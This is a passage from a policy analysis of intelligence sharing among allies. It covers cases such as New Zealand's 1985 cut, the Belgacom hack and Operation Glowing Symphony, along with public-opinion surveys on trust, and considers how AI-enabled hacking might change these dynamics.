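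*Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) cites evidence that the NSA asked the other partners to remove American content from what they gave New Zealand, and that the GCSB lost its place at an allied conference on signals intelligence. But the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, argued strongly against damaging the five-nation arrangement, and the GCSB kept intercepting traffic for its allies, including traffic from countries of little interest to New Zealand.

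The two governments fully restored the relationship on 29 August 2009, 24 years after the cut, according to an American cable that RNZ (2010) reported. They agreed to keep this secret. The quarrel had nothing to do with the two countries spying on each other or with anyone's technical skill.

Lange kept the ban. He also raised the GCSB's budget and approved a satellite-interception station at Waihopai, which opened in 1989, partly so that New Zealand would depend less on others. Even so, the GCSB thought it could not manage if it lost American collection altogether. A partner that lost the leader's AI-derived intelligence could also try to build its own capability, but it would be less likely to succeed, because training a model as good as the best American ones costs far more than a small country can afford. Open-weight models would give it somewhere to start.

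### The warning over Binyam Mohamed

The United States held Binyam Mohamed, a British resident, from 2002, later at Guantánamo Bay. In 2008 he asked the High Court in London for documents that would show what British officials knew about his mistreatment. The judges wrote seven short paragraphs summarising what American officials had told Britain's Security Service about how they had treated him. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, asked the court to leave the paragraphs out of the published judgment.

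His main reason was a warning from Washington. The State Department's legal adviser wrote that publication could harm the two countries' intelligence sharing, and other officials made clear that the Bush administration would reconsider that sharing. In *Mohamed v Secretary of State for Foreign & Commonwealth Affairs* (2009), the High Court of Justice called this a threat. The judges explained that they had agreed in February 2009 to keep the paragraphs secret because of it, not because publication would break the rule that the supplying state controls its intelligence.

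It then turned out that the British government had not asked the new Obama administration whether the threat still stood. The CIA answered in a letter that publication "may result in a constriction" of the relationship. Miliband's lawyers argued that "could" in the American position should be read as "would". The judges thought they could interpret the letter as well as he could, and in October they decided to publish. They also held that the control rule is a convention and that both countries accept an exception when a court orders disclosure, although Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, had told Miliband that the rule was inviolable.

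In February 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Mohamed v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2010), and the paragraphs were published. The White House said it was "deeply disappointed", but one of its officials said there would be no broad review of liaison with Britain, Inter Press Service reported. Two years later the UK government said that some allies had measures in place "to regulate or restrict intelligence exchanges" because of British court cases. It did not identify the allies or the measures, and at the time it was promoting a law on secret hearings that the claim helped to justify.

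This was a threatened cut, and perhaps also a small actual one. The threat kept the paragraphs secret for months without harming Washington. An ally with a lead in hacking could make the same threat if a partner's court or parliament began to examine the ally's intrusions. Judges would take the threat more seriously the more their country relied on the ally's intelligence.

### Two American cuts over Ukraine

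On 5 March 2025, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that President Trump had asked for a pause in sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Ratcliffe said Trump doubted whether President Zelensky was committed to peace (Bruton, 2025, *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*). A Ukrainian official said the pause covered all intelligence, including any unrelated to attacks inside Russia.

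The same day, CNN (2025) reported that Ratcliffe had suggested the pause might soon end, since Zelensky had said he was ready to negotiate. Six days later, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The two governments' joint statement, printed in The Star's *Text of US-Ukraine statement paving way for resumption of aid, intelligence sharing* (2025), lifted the pause immediately. The Belfer Center (2025) noted that many people saw the pause as a pressure tactic, and the timing makes any other explanation hard to defend.

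Ukraine is not a treaty ally of the United States, and it was fighting for survival with few other sources for what Washington supplied. Few partners would be so vulnerable. But the pause in intelligence sharing shows how a leading country can use a partner's dependence to pressure it. Washington did not need to accuse Ukraine of misusing intelligence, and it got the concession it wanted within a week.

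The other cut that year affected closer allies. CBS News reported in August 2025 that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had signed an order in July barring American agencies from sharing intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with any foreign government, including the Five Eyes allies. The order reportedly did not affect military intelligence for Ukraine's forces. The reports included no official reason or end date. An opinion article in the Washington Monthly traces the wider use of "NOFORN" markings on the war to 2023, when an American airman leaked Pentagon papers on the gaming site Discord. The leak may explain a general tightening, but it does not explain well why this order covered only the peace talks. It seems more likely that Washington did not want allies who might object to its negotiating position to see the intelligence behind it.

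An order like this also gives partners a reason to collect the withheld information themselves. European governments had a great deal at stake in those talks, and any with good enough hacking tools would have been tempted to use them.

### Partners that held back from Washington

In October 2025 Erik Akerboom, head of the Dutch civilian intelligence service AIVD, and Peter Reesink, head of its military counterpart MIVD, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they were sharing less intelligence with the United States. Serving chiefs almost never say this in public. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) reports that they linked their caution to Trump's increasingly autocratic course. Akerboom spoke of being alert to the politicisation of Dutch intelligence and to human rights violations, and Reesink said that "sometimes we don't share things anymore".

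The Dutch intelligence chiefs did not say how much they were withholding from the United States. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee who wrote to Gabbard about it, understood the cut to include some intelligence on Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Dutch intelligence chiefs say that certain data is no longer shared* adds that the Dutch services were moving closer to Germany, France, Britain, Poland and the Nordic countries. In April 2026 Reesink told journalists that ties with Washington remained strong, but Deutsch reported for Reuters that he also described a growing push among European agencies to rely less on Washington. The cut seems to have been selective, and probably still is.

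Britain's case is narrower and less certain. For years it had told the US Coast Guard about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean so that crews could stop and search them. In September 2025 the American military began destroying such boats with missiles. Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, cited anonymous sources who said Britain had stopped passing on this intelligence because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) says the halt began more than a month before that report, and puts the deaths from the strikes at 83 by then.

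The British government neither confirmed nor denied a report that it had stopped sharing some intelligence with the United States over strikes on drug vessels. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the United States was Britain's closest ally on intelligence (*UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false.

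Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to pick targets for the missile strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, announced on X that his security forces would suspend communications with American agencies for as long as the strikes continued.

### What prompts a cut

| Who cut, and when | What | How long | Stated reason | Part played by spying or technical strength |
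|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | Some signals and raw military intelligence to New Zealand | 24 years | Ban on nuclear ships | None in the decision |
| United States, 2008–2010 | Threat to reconsider sharing with Britain | No broad review followed | Court disclosure of American intelligence | None |
| United States, March 2025 | All intelligence to Ukraine, by Kyiv's account | About a week | Doubts about Zelensky's commitment to peace | Ukraine had no substitute for American collection |
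| United States, July 2025 | Intelligence on the peace talks, to all foreign governments | No end date reported | None given | None known |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Some intelligence to the United States | Not disclosed | Politicisation, human rights | None known |
| Britain, autumn 2025 | Intelligence on suspected drug boats | No end date reported | Illegal strikes, by anonymous accounts | None |
| Colombia, November 2025 | Security forces' contacts with American agencies | While the strikes last, by Petro's order | The strikes | None |

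In these cases, fear of legal complicity seems to have led allies to cut sharing more often than discovered spying has. Within about three months of the first strike, Britain and Colombia had reportedly halted some sharing and Canada had attached a condition. The Snowden files showed far more governments that the NSA was spying on them, but only one is known to have cut anything. The evidence is weaker for politicisation and leaks. For politicisation, it comes mainly from the Dutch case, where the chiefs mentioned it together with human rights.

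Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, lists several leaks that angered American partners, including the 2010 WikiLeaks files, the 2017 leaks of British intelligence to the American press and Trump's disclosure of Israeli intelligence that year. He also mentions that Canada put some sharing on hold over the handling of citizens' personal data. He finds that in almost every case the effect was brief and cooperation resumed.

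The expected pattern also leaves out cuts made by the leader. The United States made both the longest cut in the table and the most sweeping one, each time over policies it wanted a weaker state to change.

Allies cut intelligence sharing over complicity but seldom over spying, partly because withholding intelligence solves only the first problem. If Britain keeps a boat's position to itself, nobody can use British intelligence to sink it. But withholding reports from an ally that is reading your ministers' email does not stop the reading, and it gives the ally another reason to continue, because it now has to steal what it used to receive.

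Germany's 2015 cut in intelligence sharing at Bad Aibling fits this account quite well, because it ended Germany's own part in the NSA's spying on other Europeans. Similarly, a partner that gives an ally with an AI-enabled lead details of a network, or hosts the servers for its operation, might stop if it learned that the ally had used them against a friendly state or in a way the partner's own law forbids. A partner that simply finds that the ally has hacked its computers has much less to gain from a cut.

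### The barriers that need no quarrel

Allies leave much intelligence unshared even when no one has decided to cut back. Byman sorts the obstacles into mistrust, fear of losing autonomy, security concerns, incompatible systems and bureaucracy. He drew on more than 35 interviews with American and allied officials and experts, and took most of his examples from Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

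Fear of American spying is only one part of the mistrust he describes, and he gives it a few paragraphs. Some South Koreans suspect Washington of choosing or slanting the intelligence it shares to steer their policy. A 2016 study found that 85 percent of Seoul's signals and satellite intelligence on North Korea came from the United States, so South Korea could hardly check whether this was happening. The suspicion helped persuade it to build up its own interception. Officers from smaller services hesitate to reveal their sources because the Americans might offer those sources more money and recruit them.

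Bureaucracy causes much of the reduction in sharing. An American analyst risks punishment for sharing something by mistake, but not for marking too many reports "NOFORN" (not releasable to foreign nationals). One foreign official told Byman that information his service had given the Five Eyes later came back with that marking. Sharing often improves in a crisis, as it did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

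Byman's account suggests how an AI lead could reduce sharing even if no ally did anything wrong. He finds that the more sensitive the method, the more tightly American officials guard the intelligence it produces. Intelligence from a secret AI-built exploit would be about as sensitive as any, so partners might receive less even while the leader collected more. He also points out that officials who clear material for release by hand can't keep up with the volumes that AI now processes. The interview questions did not cover collection or methods, so hacking of allies was unlikely to come up, and he finished the study before Trump returned to office.

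These barriers also hide deliberate cuts, because a strict marking or a slow answer from a suspicious partner looks the same as ordinary caution.

### Why the public cases may mislead

Most of these cuts are known because officials chose to disclose them. Ratcliffe confirmed the Ukraine pause on television, Petro posted his order, and the Dutch chiefs gave an interview. A government that cuts sharing to protect itself from a hacker in its networks has reason to keep the cut secret, because announcing it would alert the hacker that they had been found.

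Public accounts can also misstate how deep a cut goes. Washington wanted other allies to see New Zealand punished for its ban, so the break looked more complete than it was, and the two governments later hid that they had restored sharing. When the leaked cable revealed this, Prime Minister John Key defended the secrecy by saying that his government does not comment on national security, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Key defends secrecy around closer US ties*. Anyone relying on official statements would have overestimated the cut in 1985 and, until Clinton lifted the secrecy in October 2009, would have thought it was still in force.

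Governments also choose which reasons to make public. A minister can refuse to take part in unlawful killings without embarrassment, but would look careless admitting that an ally had been reading the ministry's files. Some cuts that governments blame on politics or paperwork may therefore be responses to spying, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

Finally, five of the seven cases in the table date from 2025, when an unusually confrontational American administration was quarrelling openly with its partners. That year's cuts may reflect the administration's conduct more than how allies usually behave. No one can compare them with the cuts that stayed secret, or measure the harm either kind did.

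## Hacking operations inside allied networks

Most of the spying that allies have quarrelled over was interception. In two well-documented operations, a state's hackers entered computers on an ally's territory, which is closer to what an ally with an AI-enabled lead could do. British hackers broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom to collect intelligence, and American military hackers deleted Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. People ran both operations, years before AI could do such work. The operations show how governments behave when such hacking happens, but they are little evidence of how often an ally with AI would do it.

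### Belgacom

In June 2013 Belgacom's security staff discovered that a mail server in Brussels kept failing because someone had planted spying software, disguised as a Microsoft product, in the company's systems. Belgacom was mostly state-owned, and its customers included NATO and the main EU institutions. GCHQ had gained access in 2011 by luring engineers to a fake LinkedIn page. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) calls this the first documented case of one EU member state hacking another's critical infrastructure.

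Accounts of the motive differ. Hope's *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* names a Belgacom subsidiary that carries mobile traffic for foreign operators as the main target, and suggests that GCHQ wanted terrorist suspects' calls. VRT NWS's *Britain’s GCHQ hacked Belgacom’s computers* reports that leaked papers show GCHQ also intercepted NATO and EU communications. Those papers date from 2011 and relate to a meeting of all the Five Eyes agencies, so American and Canadian officials may have known about the intrusion two years before their NATO ally Belgium did.

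The hackers erased their software in late August 2013, but Belgian investigators had already copied it. They traced the stolen data to servers in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania, which had been rented under false identities. Some of the investigators at first suspected the NSA, but in September *Der Spiegel* published files from Snowden that named GCHQ. The investigators also found the names "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride" in the software, which in Snowden's files belong to a hacking tool that GCHQ and the NSA used. Without the leak, Belgium might have blamed the wrong ally or no one.

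The Belgian investigators faced other obstacles besides finding proof. They discussed asking Snowden to testify, but a senior prosecutor ruled it out because it might upset the United States, whose help Belgium needed in tracking terrorists. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to assist. The investigators had also traced the spying software to three internet addresses in Britain, apparently registered to front companies. When they asked who was behind the companies, Britain replied that an answer could endanger its sovereignty, security and public order. In a confidential report, prosecutors called the refusal exceptional between EU states and warned of a diplomatic incident, but the prime minister and the justice minister would not comment.

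The prosecutors reportedly advised dropping the case because they lacked admissible evidence against any individual (Hope, *New evidence that hacking of Proximus was work of British intelligence*). Britain has never acknowledged the operation. Belgacom, since renamed Proximus, spent about €50 million on better security. There is no public record of Belgium expelling anyone or sharing less intelligence with Britain.

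Belgium's caution fits Snyder's idea that the more dependent ally complains less, except that Belgium feared offending Washington over something London had done. Belonging to a close group of allies may therefore protect a state from complaints it could not have deterred alone.

It isn't certain that the whole Belgian state was a victim. Alexander De Croo, the minister responsible for telecoms, said in 2016 that Belgian intelligence might have agreed to the hack, though he offered no evidence and said he lacked access to the files. An intelligence service can consent to a hack without telling its ministers, who then can't tell whether an ally betrayed them or their own officials approved it.

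### Operation Glowing Symphony

U.S. Cyber Command is the American military's hacking force, and in 2016 the same officer ran it and the NSA. That November, Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's propaganda network in Operation Glowing Symphony. Its hackers obtained the network administrators' passwords, logged in, deleted battlefield videos and changed the passwords to lock the administrators out. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017), a Washington Post article based on interviews with about a dozen current and former officials, quotes one who said the work "didn't require exquisite tools". The trouble the operation caused with allies therefore had little to do with any technical lead.

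The issue arose because Islamic State kept its material with ordinary hosting companies around the world. The Pentagon listed about 35 countries, outside Iraq and Syria, that might be hosting some of it. Washington notified about 15 of them, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six. So at least nine or so governments received notice of an operation that did not take place in their territory, while about 20 others on the list received no notice.

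The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, obtained documents about the operation through freedom-of-information requests. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) describes a notification plan dated 4 November 2016, four days before the operation was authorised. Almost all of it is redacted, but the legible text shows that Israel and the Netherlands each had a point of contact. A diagram in U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* labels part of the plan as action by Five Eyes partners. The closest allies therefore seem to have taken part in the operation, while Germany, which had asked for a relationship like theirs, had to wait for Washington to decide whether to tell it.

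### The argument over telling Germany

The CIA director, the secretary of state, the FBI director and the director of national intelligence all wanted to notify the countries where servers would be hacked, especially allies. Officials at the CIA, the State Department and the FBI feared that hacking the servers in secret would damage cooperation on law enforcement, intelligence and counterterrorism. The FBI relies on foreign police, the CIA relies on foreign intelligence services, and the State Department would have to deal with the complaints.

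The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran both Cyber Command and the NSA, opposed them. They argued that the Pentagon already had authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet, that nothing else on the servers would be damaged, and that a warning might leak. A leak could alert Islamic State and help other adversaries discover what Cyber Command could do.

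Germany was the hardest case because of the quarrel over Merkel's phone three years earlier. One former official asked how Americans would react if an ally's operation affected servers in the United States without warning.

Officials also disagreed about how much to destroy, because wrecking the group's media network could end allies' quiet efforts to learn about it. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) quotes a former official who called this a classic case of "collect vs destroy". Ash Carter, the defence secretary at the time, later complained that the intelligence agencies tended to delay or block Cyber Command's tools to protect their collection, according to CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command’s growing pains*.

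At least one agency formally objected, and the dispute reached cabinet level. Cyber Command had planned to start at the end of September but began in November. It is still unclear what Berlin was told, and when. *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (Smeets, 2019) says that Washington notified the German government "in some fashion" without asking for its consent, and that this caused much frustration. *A Transatlantic Dialogue on Military Cyber Operations* (Chesney, Smeets and Kaminska, 2019), a workshop report, says that the Americans acted without telling Berlin beforehand. Neither account says that Germany agreed to the operation.

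Cyber Command called the operation a success, but about a month in, American intelligence officers concluded that its effect was short-lived at best because the group had restored the material or moved it to new servers.

The dispute's most lasting result was a change in how the United States approves such operations. Frustration with the delays helped persuade the Trump administration to replace the rules in 2018, and the new ones, which are classified, require less consultation between agencies. This matters for allies because they were not in the 2016 meetings, where the State Department, the CIA and the FBI argued for telling them. Those agencies now have fewer chances to make that argument.

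### Persistent engagement and defend forward

Also in 2018, the Pentagon made operations outside its own networks a routine part of its strategy. Under a policy called *persistent engagement*, Cyber Command contests hostile hackers continuously, where it once relied on restraint and the threat of punishment. The Pentagon's principle of *defend forward* calls for doing this as close as possible to where the hostile activity starts, before it reaches American computers. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command and the NSA, wrote that "if we are only defending in 'blue space' we have failed".

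American doctrine defines blue space as networks that the United States and its partners protect, red space as networks that an adversary owns or controls, wherever they are, and grey space as everything else. Smeets points out that a machine in the Netherlands counts as red if Russian military intelligence controls it. Who "controls" a machine is open to interpretation, and the ally hosting it may disagree with the American reading.

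Congress set conditions for such operations below the level of armed conflict. As Chesney and colleagues summarise them, the operation must respond to a systematic campaign against American interests by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. These conditions restrict whom Cyber Command may act against, but they do little to protect a friendly country where the adversary has rented a server.

Smeets distinguishes three roles a state may play in an ally's network. An *observer* watches what an adversary does there, a *passerby* crosses the network to reach a target elsewhere, and a *disrupter* deletes or breaks something. The United States had long played the first two roles. In 2019 Smeets knew of only one public case of disruption, the German server, but he expected the new strategy to produce many more.

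### What the strategy may cost allies

Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, warned of four harms from these operations. The most direct is lost trust, which he expected to be subtle and hard to observe. An ally may say nothing in public, as Belgium's ministers did, but share slightly less intelligence.

The strategy may also wreck allies' own intelligence work. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky reported finding a server at a research organisation in the Middle East that held spying software from at least five hacking groups, working in English, Russian, French and Spanish. If one of them had deleted files or shut the machine down, investigators would probably have come sooner and found everyone's tools. Services that spend years on one good source, such as the Dutch one that penetrated the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear, have the most to lose. The "collect vs destroy" dispute suggests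 that Smeets was right to worry. In that dispute, American spies could object inside their own government, but an ally that had kept its source secret would have had no chance to.

Adversaries can also exploit the strategy. Russian hackers choose which countries' servers to work through, and they would have reason to pick those of an American ally that objects to American operations on its soil. Washington would then have to either leave the Russians alone or quarrel with the ally. Smeets predicts this but gives no example, though trying it would take Russia very little effort.

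A final drawback is that other states may adopt the same doctrine and cite the American example to justify entering their allies' networks, including American ones. A law giving Canada's signals-intelligence agency powers to disrupt foreign threats took effect in August 2019, and participants in the workshop held that month saw signs that Britain was leaning the same way.

### A NATO memorandum

Germany and the United States had signed a memorandum on network defence in 2008, but the 2016 operation deleted files, which is an attack, so it did not explicitly breach the memorandum. Smeets (2019), in *NATO Allies Need to Come to Terms With Offensive Cyber Operations*, proposed a second memorandum to fill the gap. Allies would agree in advance how to notify each other and how much weight to give factors such as the size and imminence of the threat, the operation's chance of stopping it, the other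 damage it might cause, and whether the machine belongs to a government or a private owner.

Smeets left open whether all of NATO should sign one agreement or pairs of allies should sign their own. A common agreement would leave adversaries fewer reluctant countries to hide in, while pairs could agree more easily because some allies share far more than others. The main benefit is that officials would have the argument before an emergency, instead of spending weeks on it during one, as they did in 2016.

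Smeets admits that a state could still act in an ally's network without consent. For allies worried about another ally's lead in hacking, a larger weakness is that the memorandum covers only disruptive operations. GCHQ was collecting intelligence at Belgacom, so the memorandum would not have applied even if Britain and Belgium had signed it.

Allies also disagree about the law. HCSS's *NATO allies’ offensive cyber policy*, another article by Smeets, puts France and the Netherlands among the states that treat sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace. Britain holds that hacking into another state's systems from a distance does not violate its sovereignty. The French defence ministry holds that a hostile operation violates France's sovereignty from the moment it penetrates a French system. GCHQ therefore did not violate Belgium's sovereignty under the British view, but under the French view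 it did as soon as it got into the first engineer's computer.

Richard Harknett, a political scientist who helped develop the theory behind persistent engagement, thinks the argument is resolving itself over time. In CyberScoop's *America's allies are shifting*, he points out that Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Canada have moved towards similar doctrines. For example, the Dutch strategy of 2023 calls for a more proactive approach to threats, and Japan has pledged to introduce "active cyber defense". Allies that operate this way themselves will find it harder to object when Washington does.

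Harknett is right about the direction of change, but the change he welcomes is also the imitation that Smeets warned about. A government can want to disrupt Russian hackers without agreeing to let Americans do it on its own servers, and Harknett gives no example of one that has agreed. The change is also uneven. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, finds that most NATO members still concentrate on defending their own networks and leave offensive work to a handful of states.

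### Invited teams

Cyber Command can also enter an ally's networks by invitation. In a *hunt forward* mission, a host government asks a foreign team to search its networks for intruders. In the autumn of 2020, American and Estonian specialists together searched the Estonian defence forces' networks for hostile activity. The mission gave Estonia extra skilled help and gave the Americans an early look at tools that the same adversaries might use against them. Britain and Canada have since adopted the practice.

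Harknett argues that such missions build trust, because inviting even a friendly country into one's networks is a serious step. But some trust must exist beforehand. Estonia borders Russia, suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and relies heavily on NATO, so it had more reason than most countries to accept one. France, which puts great weight on acting independently, would be a harder test of his argument.

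When an ally invites the leader's hacking teams into its network, consent is no longer in dispute. But the teams still learn how the network is laid out, which products it runs and where its defences are weak, which would help them break in later. A lead in AI would make the teams more useful, but it would also make this knowledge easier to exploit. The host could ask to run the leader's model on its own machines, with its own staff keeping the logs, though the leader may refuse to hand over its best model.

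### What AI would change

No operation by AI agents inside an ally's network is publicly known, and the NSA's reported use of Mythos has not been publicly linked to one. Any account of what AI would change is therefore inferred from these human-run cases.

The number of operations is likely to grow faster than the capacity to review them. For Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command had to prepare a legal review, a political-military assessment and an estimate of the intelligence it might lose. Its staff found the meetings extremely time-consuming, and the command's assessment of the operation concluded that the approval process could not meet the speed and scale that such operations need. Suppose, for illustration, that officials can decide whether to notify the host country for ten foreign servers a week, and AI agents propose 200. One week's proposals would take 20 weeks to clear. A commander facing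 such a queue would press for permission to skip the step, as happened on a smaller scale after 2016.

Speed makes the problem worse. Smeets already thought in 2019 that Cyber Command could not spend months, or even days, discussing with an ally whether to shut down a hostile server. An AI agent chasing an intruder from one machine to the next might cross three countries in an hour. Allies could not consent to each step, so they would have to choose between giving permission in advance and hearing about the operation afterwards.

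AI could make notification easier. An agent could check a server against criteria like those in Smeets's memorandum and alert the host government the moment it enters. But the delay in 2016 came from officials arguing over whether to tell allies at all, and faster alerts would not remove the Pentagon's fear of leaks. If a leader with such tools gives no warning, an ally could reasonably conclude that the leader did not want to.

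Fewer people would also need to know about each operation. Allies had defenders in Washington in 2016 because other agencies heard of the plan, and Belgium learned who had hacked it because one contractor copied files. If an operation needs five people instead of fifty, fewer people could object to it or leak it. It would also be cheaper for GCHQ to meet its requirement that nobody be able to trace its hacking to Britain, for which it needed false customers and rented servers.

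The allies' defences would improve as well. Belgacom took about two years to find GCHQ's software, and a good model analysing the same logs might have found it much sooner. But a defensive system cannot easily tell whether unfamiliar code is an ally's agent or an enemy's. It may destroy the ally's agent, or lock down a ministry's network for days, before the two governments have talked.

Cyber Command considered a way around much of this in 2016. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) reports a proposal to pass some Glowing Symphony targets to allied partners to act on themselves. With AI, the leader's agents could find a hostile server in Germany and German agents could remove it within minutes. Germany would need good enough tools, and Washington would have to share information it usually keeps to itself.

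## What surveys and parliamentary debates show about trust

Belgium's ministers kept quiet about the hacking of Belgacom, so it is hard to tell from their conduct how much they still trusted Britain. Pollsters and political scientists have tried to measure trust between allies directly, by interviewing the public and counting what politicians say in parliament. This research has mostly concerned the monitoring of emails and phone calls, or the United States in general, so the results apply only indirectly to an ally that uses AI to break into computers.

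### What the public thinks of monitoring by an ally

The widest survey is in Pew Research Center's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones* (2014). Pew, an American polling organisation, interviewed 48,643 people in 44 countries between 17 March and 5 June 2014, starting about nine months after the first Snowden reports. Interviewers mentioned news reports that the American government had been monitoring emails and phone calls in many countries. They then asked whether it was acceptable or unacceptable for that government to monitor suspected terrorists, American citizens, citizens of the respondent's own country, and that country's leaders. Pew's *Topline Results* (2014) gives the full wording.

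Pew Research Center's *The American Brand* (2014) found that majorities in 37 countries objected to American monitoring of their fellow citizens, and majorities in 34 objected to monitoring of their leaders. But Germans' objections depended on the target, as 70 percent accepted American monitoring of suspected terrorists, almost the same share as among Americans.

| Country | Object to monitoring of own leaders | Object to monitoring of own citizens | Favourable view of the US, 2013 | Favourable view of the US, 2014 |
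|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 90% | 87% | 53% | 51% |
| France | 83% | 88% | 64% | 75% |
| Britain | 65% | 70% | 58% | 66% |
| Italy | 47% | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Japan | 79% | 85% | 69% | 66% |
| South Korea | 83% | 89% | 78% | 82% |
| Brazil | 83% | 94% | 73% | 65% |

Public objection did not predict how governments responded. South Koreans objected to the monitoring of their leaders as often as Brazilians did, and the Japanese nearly as often, yet Brazil's president cancelled a state visit while the Japanese and South Korean governments said very little. Since the public in both countries objected, the two governments more likely kept quiet because their officials worried about China and relied on American forces.

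Overall opinion of the United States hardly suffered, and it improved in France and Britain. Pew Research Center singled out Germany as the one country in Western Europe where America's image had slipped significantly, by 13 points since 2009, but most of that fall came between 2011 and 2012, before Snowden's disclosures. The belief that Washington respects its own people's freedoms did drop sharply, from 81 to 58 percent in Germany and from 76 to 51 percent in Brazil. German confidence in Obama fell from 88 to 71 percent. These results fit Pesu and Sinkkonen's distinction between specific trust, which fell, and general trust, which mostly held.

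In every country in the table except Germany, more people objected to the monitoring of ordinary citizens than to the monitoring of leaders. Obama's 2014 directive on foreigners' privacy therefore addressed the more common complaint in most of these countries. An ally with a lead in hacking would probably target ministries' files, and voters may be less angry about that than ministers are.

### What the leader's own voters accept

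Americans gave different answers depending on how Pew worded the question. Pew Research Center's *Most Say Monitoring Allied Leaders’ Calls Is Unacceptable* (2013) describes a survey of 1,002 adults taken between 31 October and 3 November 2013, a week after the reports about Merkel's phone. In it, 56 percent called monitoring allied leaders' phones unacceptable and 36 percent called it acceptable, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. In spring 2014 Pew asked about "leaders of other countries", and 52 percent found monitoring acceptable. Some of the change may have come from fading memories of the Merkel story, but "other countries" can also make respondents think of Russia or Iran.

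In a 2014 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, half of Americans favoured spying on Mexico, 44 percent on Israel and 40 percent on South Korea. The Council's article *Intelligence Coup of the Century* reports these results without the sample size or exact question wording, and gives no figure for a Five Eyes member. People can think spying works and still not want it done to Italy, so that belief doesn't support the article's suggestion that Americans would have accepted the Crypto AG operation.

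A president who wanted to hack allies could therefore expect the American public to be divided and probably inattentive. Only 22 percent of Americans told Pew in November 2013 that they were following the surveillance stories very closely.

### German trust before and after the Merkel disclosure

The German public broadcaster ARD has for years commissioned DeutschlandTrend, a telephone poll that regularly asks whether the United States is a partner Germany can trust.

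| When | Share of Germans who trusted the US as a partner |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | 76% |
| 2013, before the first leaks | 65% |
| 1–3 July 2013 | 49% |
| 4–5 November 2013, after the report on Merkel's phone | 35% |
| November 2016 | about 59% |
| Early 2017, after Trump took office | 22% |
| 5–7 January 2026 | 15% |

The 2009 figure comes from DW's *Germans lose trust in US* (2013), and the July 2013 poll of 1,005 people from Business Standard's *German trust in US plunges amid spy claims* (2013). The Local's *German trust in US battered by spying* (2013) covers the November poll of 1,002 people, in which 61 percent said the United States could not be trusted. Samples of that size would rarely differ by more than about four points by chance, so both falls in 2013 were real. Reports that the United States had monitored Merkel's phone may not fully explain the second fall, because a budget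 dispute had also shut down much of the American government for 16 days that October.

In November 2013, Germans distrusted Washington but gave the matter little priority. That month, Ipsos' *Arbeitslosigkeit und Mindestlohn wichtigste Probleme* (2013) reported that 20 percent of respondents, unprompted, named unemployment and the minimum wage as the main political problem, and that the NSA was insignificant by comparison.

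By September 2014, German opinion was mixed. *Grudge Against the Elder Brother* (Petersen, 2014) described an Allensbach Institute poll in which 66 percent of Germans called the NSA's surveillance a major scandal. Asked to choose between two arguments, 48 percent agreed that close friends don't spy on each other and that doing so is a great betrayal of trust, while 40 percent agreed that intelligence services exist to collect information and that Germany's does it too. Petersen thought that news of the BND listening to American politicians had probably blunted the anger.

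Sixty percent still wanted Germany to work closely with the United States, only four points fewer than in January 2013. The share who thought NATO membership was the best way to keep Germany safe had risen from 59 percent in 2011 to 71 percent. Petersen attributed the rise to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

Trust then recovered, although Germany never got its no-spy agreement. It stood at 59 percent in November 2016, before falling 37 points to 22 percent in early 2017, according to figures reported by IBTimes UK. Trump's arrival reduced trust more in a few months than both of the 2013 disclosures together. Spying by an ally seems to do serious but temporary damage to public trust, at least when the next few years bring reasons to value the ally and no new scandal of the same size.

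### Trust in the Bundestag

Brugger (2019) argues that how politicians talk about the United States matters much more for policy than what individuals feel about it, and that it is unclear what respondents have in mind when a pollster asks whether they "trust" a country. He therefore coded speeches in the German parliament and newspaper opinion pieces from 2000 to 2014. He treats trust as someone trusting someone else to do something, so for each statement that presented the Americans as trustworthy or untrustworthy, he could record who was speaking, whom the speaker meant (such as a president or the American state), and on what issue.

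Over the period, trust fell significantly among centre-right politicians, who had traditionally been the most pro-American. Trust in presidents rose and fell sharply, but trust in the United States as a state declined steadily. The NSA affair also damaged trust in the German-American security partnership, which had stayed stable even during the two countries' bitter quarrel over the invasion of Iraq under George W. Bush.

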